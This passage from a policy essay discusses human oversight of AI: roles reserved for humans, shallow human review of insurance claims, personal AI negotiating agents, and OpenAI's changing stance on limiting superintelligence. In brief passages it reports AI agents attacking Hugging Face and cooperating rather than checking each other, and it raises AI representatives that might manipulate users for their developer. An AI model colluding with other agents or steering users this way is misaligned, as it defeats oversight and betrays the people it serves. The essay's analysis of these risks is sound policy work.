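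Some critics want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Fithian wants developers to stop training new frontier models while governments negotiate a deal with China, so that society can adapt to the AI it already has. That pause would give people time for the adaptation Altman is confident they can make. A ban would be easier to describe than a sliding limit, though no easier to enforce abroad.

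### Roles reserved for humans

Instead of limiting what AI can do, the law can limit what people may let it decide. There are already several examples:

| Role | Existing rule | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | The EU's AI Act states that AI may support judges but the final decision must remain human | A judge may adopt the AI's draft |
| Legislator | The US Constitution requires members of the House to be at least 25 and to have been citizens for seven years | Members may let AI write their bills |
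| Commander | In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI may supply the warning and the options |
| Insurance reviewer | Arizona requires a human to review certain health claims before an insurer denies them | The reviewer may spend very little time on each |

Such rules protect self-government because they keep responsibility with someone whom others can question or remove. They also preserve some of the skills people would need to take work back from AI. But they assume that the person in the role exercises judgement.

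Health insurance shows how easily that can fail. American insurers process more than 5 billion claims a year, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, which a software vendor produced. If a tenth of those claims needed human review, insurers would need about 46,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each, but fewer than 800 to spend ten seconds. They could name a human reviewer for each of these claims either way, and the ten-second reviews would cost far less.

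Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When the systems later made mistakes, people were less able to notice even obvious ones. Several American states now require human review of some government uses of AI, and Spatola worries that officials will assume a human reviewer is exercising judgement just because one is present.

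The best reply is to regulate reviewers' working conditions as well as their job title. Rules could require reviewers to form their own view first, like the staff of the checking hospital board, and inspectors could test them with planted errors. Reviewers also need to be able to object without being punished, as the consultant Dan Leiva says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. All of this costs money, and a legislature would have to require insurers to spend it.

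The main drawback of keeping people in control is sometimes that it slows decisions. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that if a human must approve each step in defending a computer network, an attacker who lets AI decide will act much faster. People could instead set the rules in advance, watch the results and intervene when something looks wrong. That may be good enough for blocking suspicious internet traffic, but it would be a bad way to run nuclear forces, where delay gives people time to discover that a warning was false.

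Reserved roles also leave most people out, because a country needs few judges, legislators or commanders. Juries are an exception, since nearly any citizen may have to serve and jurors don't need to be experts to decide a case. Countries could use similar panels for important decisions about AI. Without such panels, most people would still depend on elections to influence those who hold reserved roles.

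### AI representatives for each person

Someone without time to read a 400-page bill could ask an AI system to read it, explain how it affects her and object on her behalf. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that everyone could have a software agent that learns their views and votes on individual laws for them. In 2024 Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, imagined that each person would have ten or more agents negotiating with everyone else's, as he recalls in *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues' AI delegates are a related idea.

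Trials have tested only parts of this proposal. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo used language models to predict which policies individual Brazilians would prefer. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that people supported every policy from their own political side. But the models did not vote on anyone's behalf, and predictions based on a person's past views could miss a change of mind after a debate.

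In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, Claude agents negotiated to buy and sell belongings for some of the company's employees. People represented by a more capable model got better deals, and those with the weaker model did not seem to notice. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because if representation depends on what people can pay, poor people may get a slightly worse deal in every negotiation without knowing it. A government could provide everyone with an equally good representative, much as many countries provide lawyers to defendants, but companies and rich people might still buy better ones.

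Even an excellent AI representative can use only the bargaining power its client already has, so someone else has to make sure people have some. Suppose an employee's work brings in 100, she could earn 40 elsewhere, and her employer would get nothing without her. If they split the gain of 60 equally, she gets 70. Now suppose an AI system could do the job and leave the employer with 55. The gain from employing her falls to 5, so an equal split gives her 42.5, and even the best negotiator could get her no more than 45.

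The proposal therefore protects society as a cooperative venture only while people have something to offer or rights that others must respect. It could do more for self-government by helping voters follow what their representatives do. The proposal assumes that each system is loyal to its user, that users can replace it, and that it doesn't subtly teach them to want what suits its developer.

Altman makes a related case for having many AIs, though he is mostly concerned with the balance of power between AI systems. In a podcast interview that Parekh describes, Altman said he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one vastly superior mind. He thinks society is robust because many people keep each other in check, and he hopes AI systems could do the same.

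How well AI systems can check one another depends on how independent they are. If five unrelated systems each miss a certain kind of fault one time in five, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss it one time in five. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated instead of stopping each other. Using systems from different developers would help, but a group of slightly superhuman agents might be far more capable than any one of them. OpenAI's proposed limits would have to apply to such groups as well as to single models.

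### What OpenAI conceded and what it kept

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence widely available, trusting society to adapt. OpenAI gradually moved away from this position. In November 2025 it said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, and asked whether to slow development at some point (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*).

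The 2026 essay goes much further and concedes that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control. If so, solving alignment does not make it safe to leave the rest to society's capacity to adapt. OpenAI now also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position" for him, in a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces.

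OpenAI kept the rest of the plan. It still considers it imperative to build smarter AI and wants many companies to compete. In *built for broad benefit*, it says the future will be safer if power is widely distributed and more of the world can help build resilience. Altman still expects that "Society and the model will evolve together", as he said in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

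The essay mostly uses "people" where Altman used "society", which is an improvement. A world of thriving institutions run entirely by AI might count as a society, but it would not leave people in control. However, the essay uses "people" both as the standard for measuring AI's intelligence and as those who should be in charge. A system only slightly smarter than the best scientists could meet the intelligence standard while a single company controlled it.

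OpenAI also does not explain how people would exercise control. It calls how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence a question "that society must answer", but Altman never defined "society". OpenAI's users, American voters, the world's governments and the few companies that negotiate the standards could give very different answers.
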